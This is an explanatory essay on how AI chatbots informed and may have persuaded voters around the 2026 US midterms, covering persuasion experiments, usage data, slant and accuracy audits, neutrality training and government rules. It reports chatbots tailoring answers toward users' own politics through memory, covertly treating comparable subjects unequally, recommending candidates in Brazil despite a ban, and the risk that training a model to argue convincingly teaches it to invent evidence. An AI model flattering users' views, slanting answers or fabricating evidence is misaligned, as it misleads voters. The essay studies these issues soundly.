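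The same models can seem very persuasive in experiments and weak elsewhere. According to Tadepalli, AI moved opinions about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did in the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) accepts that result but thinks the advantage probably does not carry over outside the lab, and stresses that current persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to measure.

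Campaigns also face opponents with the same tools. If two opposing campaigns reach the same voters with equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect cancels out, as it does with advertisements. The effects are less likely to cancel out when one side spends far more, when an issue has no organised opposition, or when a company slants its own chatbot, because a rival campaign cannot reply inside it.

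Tadepalli looks for signs of persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it. Effective Republican messaging should have produced a late swing toward Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This comparison could reveal only a very large effect, because polls miss for many reasons and a four-point error could hide a one-point gain from advertising. Advertisements also lack the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive.

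The long record of small campaign effects supports the sceptics more strongly. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections was zero. Covert persuasion shifted opinions about basic income about as much as an ordinary campaign advertisement shifts voters' ratings of a candidate. A new medium would have to overcome the same obstacles as older ones, including inattention, party loyalty and competing messages.

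In another essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI could do more harm by eroding trust than by persuading voters. People who believe that AI has rigged an election may reject the result even if AI changed hardly any votes. Schroeder and colleagues similarly argue that some operators of swarms may welcome exposure, because it leaves people unsure which accounts are real.

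### Shift, reinforcement and uniformity

Chatbots could affect public opinion in ways that an average does not show. In a hypothetical city, half the residents oppose a rent cap and half support it. The table gives each group's average support for the cap on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Opponents | Supporters | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Shift toward the cap | 35 | 75 | 55 |
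| Reinforcement of both sides | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Greater uniformity | 35 | 65 | 50 |

Public opinion could shift to one side without anyone planning it, because most models lean left by default and millions of people use them. The best evidence suggests the shift would be small, since Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from politically leaning models that behaved naturally. However, their experiment did not cover years of use. The social media test suggests that a strong slant on a subject people discuss could have an effect for at least several weeks.

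Chatbots could reinforce people's opinions by telling them what they want to hear. Some chatbots mirror their users' politics, but evidence that this hardens opinions is lacking. Kim and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeing chatbot did not make people's positions more extreme. Reinforcement may affect action more than opinion, since most of the signatures gained in the petition experiments came from people who already supported the cause. If chatbots mainly mobilise existing supporters, they could change turnout or donations without changing opinion polls.

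The experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to measuring greater uniformity of opinion, because their assistant argued against whatever each person believed. People who had opposed basic income moved 0.057 SD toward it, and people who had supported it moved 0.022 SD away. Supporters outnumbered opponents nearly two to one, so the movements almost cancel, and average opinion shifted by less than 0.01 SD. These estimates are imprecise, but they show how an experiment can find persuasion while average opinion hardly changes.

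Uniformity would more likely come from many people consulting a few similar models. In IssueBench, models from different companies shared many default stances. But Amayuelas and colleagues found that the wording of a request affected the slant of a passage far more than the choice of model, so people who phrase the same question differently may still get different answers.

Uniformity can be harmful even when the shared answer is no worse than people's own judgement. Suppose 101 voters each have a 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether a policy will work. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. If they all adopt the answer of one chatbot that is also right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Real voters are never fully independent and would not all obey a chatbot,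 so the loss of accuracy would be smaller. Measuring that loss would require following regular users and non-users for years and comparing the spread of their opinions as well as the averages, which none of these experiments did.

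## What chatbots told voters and how voters used them

Estimates of how many Americans ask AI about elections run from 8 to 40 percent. The Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of US adults were using chatbots for that purpose in October, a few weeks before the midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton research group, cites an estimate from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that 40 percent of adults have used AI for election-related information.

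Most of the gap probably comes from what each poll counted. Pew's figure covers current use for one set of elections, and broader questions produce higher numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, about 56 percent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent did so at least occasionally. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how tariffs work would count toward that 44 percent but not toward Pew's 8 percent. Questions about future plans produce numbers in between. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* cites a May poll by Change Research in which 15 percent of voters expected to use chatbots to learn about candidates.

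Polls about chatbots also miss people who read the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. About 65 percent of Americans say they see such summaries at least sometimes. A voter who looks up a candidate and reads only the summary gets AI-written election information without opening a chatbot.

Of the 427 people in Pew's sample who used chatbots for election information, 76 percent looked up candidates' positions and 71 percent checked claims they had come across elsewhere (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Forty percent, or about 3 percent of all U.S. adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

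### What people asked Claude

Company records don't depend on what people remember or admit, but each company's cover only its own product. Anthropic classified a week of conversations for a report it published in mid-October. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. The table shows shares of US conversations in Claude's consumer app.

| Subject of the conversation | Week sampled for the October report | Election Day |
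|---|---|---|
| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |

The share of conversations about elections or voting rose about tenfold. These conversations made up about a tenth of political conversations in the earlier week and at least half on Election Day.

Earlier data suggest that elections cause such rises. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses Anthropic's figures for April and May 2026. In eight states with May primaries, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20 percent, relative to 22 states that voted later. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of 210 topics rose more in those states than politics did.

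Politics made up about half a percent of conversations in the spring data, less than a tenth of the share in the October report. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the spring data counted conversations mainly about politics, while the October report included any that touched on public policy or social issues.

In the spring data, about half of the political conversations produced an explanation and only 3 percent produced advice or a recommendation. In the October sample, people asked Claude how to vote in 0.01 percent of conversations, or roughly 2 percent of those about elections. Pew's 40 percent is far higher partly because Pew counted people rather than conversations. Someone who has ten conversations about candidates and one about how to choose counts fully toward Pew's figure, but only one of those eleven conversations counts toward Anthropic's. Suggestions about how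 to choose are also a broader category than requests for a candidate's name.

Anthropic reports that people asking about low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. Many voters know nothing about the candidates in such contests.

Interviews with voters fit this pattern. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a Californian who turned to Claude because there were 61 candidates for governor, and a Baltimore voter whose research took one hour, down from 20 for the previous election. Another voter, Mia Taylor, photographed her Los Angeles ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically, it advised her to choose Karen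 Bass for mayor over Nithya Raman.

Taylor got progressive advice because she asked for it. A harder problem arises if a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics even when they ask a neutral question.

### ChatGPT's answers in people's own accounts

The Princeton group tested for this adjustment in the last four days before the midterms. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party and then installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions to ChatGPT through the participants' accounts. The extension did not send anyone's party to ChatGPT, though ChatGPT could have inferred it from earlier conversations.

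The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question four times per person, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

The repeats are necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question and memory setting stay the same. Two LLM judges rated each answer on a seven-point scale, where negative scores favour the Democratic side. Suppose that, on average, two answers with the same memory setting differ by 0.8 points, while an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.9. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 points of the difference, and the rest is ordinary variation.

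The researchers found a memory effect of about that size, 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or roughly 0.1 points. Turning memory on moved answers an average of 0.10 SD toward the participant's own party.

The shift is small, about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point while the rest stay the same. The SD here measures the spread of ratings across answers, so this result can't be compared with a persuasive effect of 0.10 SD, where the SD measures the spread of people's opinions.

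Individual answers can change much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. That answer became neutral as it moved toward the user's party, so a shift toward the user does not always make an answer more slanted.

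The judges found only 2 outright endorsements among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Convovo tested which candidate models favoured when forced to name one, while the Princeton audit came closer to what a voter would see after asking once. The Princeton group found no substantial differences in sources or tone between answers with and without memory, and suggests that the slant comes from what the answers emphasise.

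These results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The evidence for a shift toward the user's party is statistically weaker than the evidence that memory changes slant at all. People who let researchers send questions through their accounts may differ from other users, and they could hide parts of the answers before sharing them. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personalisation, because a model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location. The audit could therefore understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users.

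### Audits that put the same questions to several models

Other audits covered more models and questions but did not use people's own accounts. In the largest, a team at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost every day from July 2024 to the presidential election in November (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

Starting a question with "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" changed the answers, more in some models than in others. This supports the Princeton finding, but a stated identity is a much stronger cue than a stored memory.

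The MIT team also measured which adjectives the models associated with each candidate. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris's scores rose for "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Donald Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers caution that news events did not necessarily cause these changes. The changes alone also don't show slant, because a model whose answers accurately reflected how the public saw the candidates would also describe them differently as the campaign went on.

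Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Of the answers about elections, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error, so more than half failed for other reasons alone. The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because an answer with poorly chosen sources counts the same as one that gives the wrong election date, and it does not measure how often chatbots are politically slanted.

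The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, tested whether chatbots give voters correct instructions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 ordinary and 5 leading questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers in June 2026.

The ordinary questions covered subjects such as registration, identification and voting by mail. Analysts compared each answer with a reference compiled from official sources, and sorted the faulty ones into three groups:

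- incomplete or unclear, if the core was right but a voter who relied on it could still miss a deadline or lose a ballot;
- outdated, if it presented old dates or rules as current;
- inaccurate, if it contradicted the reference or invented a requirement.

Analysts rated 71 percent of the English answers accurate and complete. They found 16 percent incomplete or unclear, while outdated answers and inaccurate ones each made up about 6 percent. Only 55 percent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, mainly because they left out more.

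| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, so chance could move a score by several points. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were clearly ahead of the other four, whose order could be due to chance.

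Some errors could have caused people to lose their vote or go to needless trouble. Every model, in at least one language, wrote that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled in 2025 that it could not. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The leading questions contained false or misleading claims about topics such as noncitizen voting and voting machines. The models refuted 91 percent of these claims in English and 89 percent in Spanish, and affirmed 1 to 2 percent. They did worse on claims that are harder to check. For example, five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. ISD graded the answers against the public record, so the scores measure accuracy, though someone who believes a claim might still see its refutation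 as political bias.

The ISD audit did not test whether errors favoured a party, though Spanish speakers did get worse instructions. Errors that mostly reached one party's voters could affect an election even if every answer were politically neutral in tone.

Other organisations found similar problems with accuracy. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 battleground races and reports that accuracy differed substantially between platforms and between English and Spanish. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

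Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Ekō, a campaign group, found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave false or misleading information and recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*. That machine-written summary omits the number of questions and the error rate, so it is unclear how often the chatbots did either. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports both misleading answers and candidate recommendations in the United States.

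### Slant through sources

Slant that a chatbot picks up from web search can be hard to spot. Suppose a group campaigning for a rent cap runs a website that looks like a local newspaper. If a chatbot cites the site as news, it passes on the group's choice of facts, and the link makes the answer look better supported. A tester who looks only for loaded wording will miss the slant.

De la Fuente and colleagues found little sign of this in answers to the ordinary questions. Government sites made up 60 percent of the citations and civic non-profits about another 25 percent, and no model tended to cite partisan sources. But official websites cover registration deadlines and identification rules, not which candidate would do more for renters, so a chatbot answering that question has to use other sources.

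Answers to the leading questions drew more on the news media, which supplied 40 percent of citations. Muse Spark took 20 percent of its citations from social media, almost all of them from Facebook and Instagram, which belong to its developer, Meta. Gemini had far fewer social media citations, but 77 percent of them were to YouTube, which belongs to Google. A developer's other businesses may therefore affect which sources its chatbot uses, although Grok never linked to X.

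Chatbots drew on more varied sources for questions about candidates. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) summarises what campaign workers saw when they monitored answers about the governor's race. Chatbots relied heavily on local non-profit newsrooms and often cited Facebook, including public posts and comments. They also constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements, although only one of the four candidates the group tracked had submitted a statement, so only that candidate's own words could reach voters through the page. An answer can therefore favour a candidate even if the model has no political lean and nobody has tried to manipulate it.

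The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists now publish more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. The practice is called generative engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation. Higher Ground Labs advises campaigns to supply accurate, substantial material to the sources they use, including official candidate statements and the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. It invests in campaign technology for the American left, so it has a commercial interest in campaigns believing they can shape chatbots' answers. Neither account measures how much these efforts change the answers.

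Some of this work improves answers. If the three missing candidates had submitted statements, voters would have had fuller information. The risk is that the campaign that publishes the most gets the best answers. Yamil Velez, who worked on the eight-week persuasion experiment, told the newspaper that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media.

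That advantage should be greatest in obscure contests. In a presidential race, one campaign's new web page competes with thousands of articles, but in a judicial race it may be one of the few search results. Claude's users also asked for help deciding most often in obscure contests, and opinions there may be easier to change, as on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure.

### Developer access and everyday products

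ISD tested five of its six models through developer access, which may leave out the system prompt, filters, election safeguards and memory that are built into the products voters use. ISD turned on web search, set each request's location to the relevant state and used the models that companies offer free to consumers, which brought its test closer to ordinary use. Researchers typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, so Meta's results are not directly comparable with the rest.

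The audit tested models through developer access, so its results may be better or worse than those of the product voters use. Election safeguards may make a product more accurate than the audit suggests, while memory may add a slant that a test without user history cannot detect. Anthropic's even-handedness scores also leave out any slant from memory.

Audits also ask simpler questions than voters do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, a California voter tells Claude that he is a "centrist liberal", names his favourite political writers, and asks for a comparison of the candidates and advice on each race. A fair answer to him should differ from a fair answer to a conservative, so an auditor who counts every difference between users' answers as slant would mark down a chatbot for doing what its users asked. The Princeton audit mostly avoids this problem by asking the same question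 in the same account with memory on and off, but to do so it leaves out the follow-up questions that real voters ask.

It also matters when the answers were collected. ISD collected its answers almost five months before the election, and companies may have changed their models and safeguards by November. In the California primary, chatbots that searched the web picked up news within hours, while some answers that relied on training data discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential campaign without mentioning his current run for governor. The MIT team wants researchers to repeat its study at every election, which would at least show how much the answers change between elections.

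### Whether the answers changed any votes

Neither audits nor usage figures can show whether anyone's view changed. A voter who asks Claude about a judge may follow its advice, ignore it, or use it to confirm a decision already made. The voters in the New York Times article felt more confident about their ballots, but they may not have voted differently.

There are reasonable arguments for both a small and a large effect. Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from leaning models that behaved naturally. The shift the Princeton group found is small, and it moves answers toward views the user already holds, which leaves less room to change a vote. But a reader commenting on the Free Systems article argues that people ask about things they are unsure of, so information they seek out may affect them more than information a researcher puts in front of them. This is most plausible for judges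 and ballot measures, where a voter may have no other source.

Pew found that 11 percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of older adults. Because chatbot users are younger, comparing their votes with those of other voters would not show whether chatbots made the difference. A better study would invite a random half of a group of voters to research their ballots with a chatbot, then ask everyone how they voted. If the invited half chose differently in the judicial races but not in the Senate race, that would be good evidence that chatbots influence choices in the contests voters know least about.

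## Neutrality as a goal: company training and government rules

A company has to decide what counts as politically neutral before it can train a chatbot to be neutral, and the large developers describe their aims differently. Governments have also started to set rules for the models they buy and for what chatbots and campaigns may do during elections.

### What the companies aim for

Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed, which it defines as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Claude is meant to describe each side in terms that side would accept, and to avoid volunteering political opinions. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says most professionals who deal with the public show the same reticence. The constitution also lets operators change these defaults within limits, so a business could use Claude to build a product that takes a side.

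OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes ChatGPT as objective by default, with settings that let users change its tone but not the facts. The company's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in one direction.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics. It wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025).

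Google has been more restrained. Metaxa and Engler report that it originally restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and more recently has had Gemini present both sides. Bernard (2026) notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Google's elections statement does not discuss bias. xAI promotes Grok as a truth-seeking model. Bernard found no clear elections policy at xAI and cites a newspaper report that Grok will readily endorse candidates.

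The table shows how a chatbot might answer a resident who asks, "Should our city cap rents?" if its developer followed each aim literally.

| Aim | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Even-handedness (Anthropic) | The best case for the cap and the best case against it, in similar depth, with no recommendation |
| Objectivity (OpenAI) | The evidence on rents and housing supply, then the priorities on which people disagree |
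| Both sides (Meta, and Google's recent practice) | The main arguments of supporters and opponents, perhaps without weighing them |
| Restriction (Google's practice in 2024) | No answer if the cap is on the ballot |
| Truth-seeking (xAI) | A verdict, if the model finds the evidence strong enough |

The answers would overlap, because Anthropic also asks for accuracy and OpenAI also wants users to see several perspectives. They would differ most where the evidence favours one side. An objective answer might open with most economists' view that rent control does not improve the supply of affordable housing. A tenant could fairly call that slanted, because it puts housing supply ahead of security. A both-sides answer might list the economists' view as one argument among several, which an economist could call misleading.

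A company's aims can also conflict. Anthropic has trained Claude not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but wants it to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. In the 2025 comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le, Claude, when instructed to argue, changed people's opinions more than any other model.

OpenAI deals with persuasion partly through rules for its customers. It bans political advertisements on its platform and prohibits customers from using its products for mass campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. Bernard points out that OpenAI's formal usage policy is stricter and bans any use for political campaigning.

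### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Companies publish little detail about how they train for neutrality. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in full. The method targets covert political bias, the paper's term for when a model takes no open position but treats comparable subjects differently. In the paper's example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

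The researchers list 38 techniques of covert bias in seven categories:

- selecting information;
- framing and emphasis;
- loaded wording;
- assigning credit and blame;
- choosing and describing sources;
- deflecting arguments;
- demanding more proof from one side.

Some of these are subtle. For example, the sentence "His speech was well received, but it included controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than the same two facts in reverse order.

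Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They ask the model to describe each subject in turn as good, bad, right and wrong, with five wordings of each request, which gives 1,000 pairs of requests. One score measures how similar the rhetoric is within each pair, and the other measures how helpful each answer is. A model needs to do well on both, because it could keep its rhetoric similar by hedging everything, or be fully helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side the user names.

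Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. The model wrote answers to about 1,000 requests on topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Half of the requests asked how good or bad something was, and the reward depended only on helpfulness, ranging from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

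The other half asked the model to "tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini had already written two reference answers that seemed neutral but had a hidden left-wing or right-wing spin. The judge placed the new answer on a five-step scale between them and rated its helpfulness. The reward was the product of two numbers:

reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
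|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the references, substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| One step off the midpoint, substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Midway, but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| As slanted as a reference answer, substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken output | any | 0 | 0 |

A substantive answer with a slight slant therefore scores higher than a perfectly balanced but evasive one. If the researchers had added the two numbers instead, the evasive answer would have scored as high as the slanted one.

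GPT-5.5 graded the final test, so the model did not face the judge that had trained it.

| Model | Similar rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

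The last two rows suggest that instructions alone reduce helpfulness. Anthropic's system prompt made Claude's rhetoric more similar across pairs but made its answers less helpful by about the same amount. The training improved both similarity and helpfulness.

The comparison with frontier models gives the trained model an advantage, because "Tell me how good X is" was both a training request and one of the five wordings in the test. Anthropic's even-handedness test uses different wordings, so it gives better evidence that the training generalises. The trained model's score on that test rose from 82 to 98 percent. The trained model also had the highest average under three other judges, although the order of the frontier models varied by judge.

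The helpfulness score can also hide unequal treatment of the two sides because it averages the ratings of individual answers. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same score as one that half-helps both. Only the rhetoric score compares the two sides directly.

Training changed the model's preferences as well as its style. Its choices between US policies moved toward the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The researchers also had it make trade-offs between the lives of people with different politics. Before training, it typically weighted a group's lives about 28 times more or less than those of moderates, and afterwards about 5 times more or less.

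Phan and colleagues report that the method preserves helpfulness, but their main evidence comes from political requests, which does not show whether the model became worse at mathematics, coding or getting facts right. Accuracy is the greatest concern because the reward has no separate term for it. A model rewarded for arguing convincingly that anything is good or bad may learn to invent evidence.

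Balance also depends on the reference answers. If Gemini writes a mild left-wing spin and a strong right-wing one, the midpoint is right of centre, and training teaches the model to aim for it. The researchers checked for this and rejected GPT-5.5 as a source because only 45 percent of its pairs were distinct enough to use, compared with 98 percent of Gemini's. But no person wrote or labelled any of the reference answers. The topics are also American or Western, and the training covers single answers, not conversations.

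### United States federal policy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It bars agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025) and calls diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives a threat to reliable AI.

The order sets two principles for the LLMs that agencies buy. A model must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order does not regulate chatbots offered to the public, but a company that sells similar models to agencies and the public has a reason to train them all to the government's standard.

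In October 2025, it was still unclear how a company could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued procurement guidance. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

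Vendors therefore have to provide documents rather than reach a set score on a particular test. This makes compliance practical and avoids making one disputed test official. But it leaves agencies to judge whether a model is neutral, and under the order, a vendor that loses a contract for non-compliance may have to pay for removing its system. A cautious company might train its model to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes.

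The political argument continued after the guidance, and Vice President Vance made accusations of bias in December 2026. In May of that year, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, had asked seven companies to disclose their data sources and publish any audits of answers about candidates (Office of Rep. Lawler (2026)).

A request for fairness can also favour one side. In their letter, they ask companies to promise not to down-rank official campaign and congressional websites. Sitting members of Congress have both kinds of site, while most challengers have only a campaign site.

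Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review that found that, by the summer, states had proposed several laws on election misinformation from chatbots but enacted none.

### Rules in Brazil and the European Union

Brazil regulates election content more directly. For the 2024 municipal elections, its electoral court required campaigns to label AI-made material and banned deepfakes. Campaigns could use chatbots to contact voters, but not to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. In March 2026 the court barred AI providers from suggesting candidates to users, even when users ask for a suggestion. Ekō reported that four chatbots recommended candidates before the 2026 elections, which suggests that such a ban is hard to enforce.

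The refusal that the Brazilian ban requires might count against a model in OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests. Bernard questions whether refusing to discuss a topic is a sign of political bias. A chatbot that declines to name any candidate treats them all alike, but it doesn't help a voter facing a long ballot of unfamiliar judges.

European Union law does not require chatbots to be politically neutral. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but exempts tools that only help campaigns with tasks such as organisation. A chatbot built by a party to win votes fits the high-risk category well. A general assistant that a user asks how to vote is a less clear case, because its developer can argue that it is not intended to influence votes.

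The EU's code of practice for developers of the largest models also covers harmful manipulation. Metaxa and Engler think this could include manipulating a model's political answers or using it to make propaganda. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since October 2025, a separate regulation has required political advertisements to carry labels that identify the sponsor. It also restricts the use of personal data to target them. The regulation covers advertisements written by people or machines, but not ordinary chatbot answers that nobody paid for.

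### The dispute over neutrality

Critics argue that neutrality can conflict with accuracy. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality benefits the public when misinformation is more common in right-aligned political discussion, because a model that treats both sides' claims alike would favor the less accurate side. They also cite the finding that reward models trained on true statements lean left, but this is weaker evidence.

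One pair used by Phan and colleagues matches drug decriminalisation with the War on Drugs. If the evidence shows that one of these policies did more harm, an accurate model should criticise it more severely, but the test would record the difference as bias. The researchers' list of techniques includes false balance, so a grader has to judge the facts to decide which differences are justified.

Another objection is that nobody can define neutrality without making political choices. Someone has to decide which subjects are counterparts, which words are neutral and where the midpoint is. Anthropic concedes that the more dimensions of even-handedness a test covers, the less likely models are to pass. Hardly any model would pass a test that required words such as "although" in the same place in both answers, while a test that compared only length would miss persuasive language. Anthropic sensibly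 chose something in between, but another tester could choose differently and get a different ranking of the models.

Critics also worry that governments will set the standard for neutrality. Experts told Axios that Meta's effort seemed designed more to please the right than to make its model neutral. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* makes a similar charge, citing a trait used in training that concerns respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions".

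The case against Anthropic is weaker than the quotation makes it seem, because the full trait mentions progressive viewpoints alongside traditional values and, according to Fortune, Anthropic has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, more than a year before the order. Even if government pressure did not cause the original policy, it could affect later ones, and it could come from any party. Metaxa and Engler mention a prediction by Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, that laws will stop LLMs from giving information about reproductive rights.

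Defenders reply that paired requests can test equal treatment without settling who is right. This works well for writing tasks, where the user has chosen the side, but less well for questions such as whether a rent cap would reduce homebuilding, because the answer should follow the evidence even if that pleases one side.

In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall proposes using public perception as the standard for neutrality. He argues that measuring how users see a model's slant and adjusting the model accordingly could produce models that more people trust. Users would then define neutrality instead of companies and officials. However, users can miss omissions and mistake unwelcome facts for slant. Phan and colleagues suggest aiming for the recommendations of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before deciding. This would deal better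 with ignorance than relying on users' perceptions, but a majority of the assembly can still be wrong, and the version they cite uses LLMs to simulate the members.

Defenders of neutrality also argue that a few companies should not be able to tilt public debate. Lawler and Gottheimer warn that even a small bias could shape voters' perceptions when one system answers tens of millions of people. The experiments so far suggest that a mild default slant changes few minds, but the argument does not depend entirely on large effects. A company can change its chatbot's politics overnight without telling anyone, and voters have no say in it. Disclosure and outside testing would address that problem even if people disagree about what neutrality means.

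### Continuous independent monitoring

Metaxa and Engler propose that researchers ask chatbots the same political questions every day or week and keep the answers permanently. One-off audits miss changes between tests, and nobody can go back to find out what a chatbot would have answered last month. Without a record, a researcher who suspects that a change in a chatbot affected an election has no past answers to compare with the votes.

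Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, sends language models questions on hundreds of topics each week. In August 2025 it recorded a possible increase in GPT-4.1's refusals on content about Israel. The following month, while Texas legislators debated a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion, then returned to its usual rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that this timing cannot prove that OpenAI changed its policy. Because the system tracks hundreds of topics, some brief jumps will coincide with news events by chance.

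Cost is the most immediate obstacle. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each question 15 to 25 times. Asking one question on each of 300 topics 20 times a week would take 6,000 answers per model each week, or about 1.6 million a year for five models in a single language. They want companies to offer cheaper access for research, and foundations and universities to share the infrastructure.

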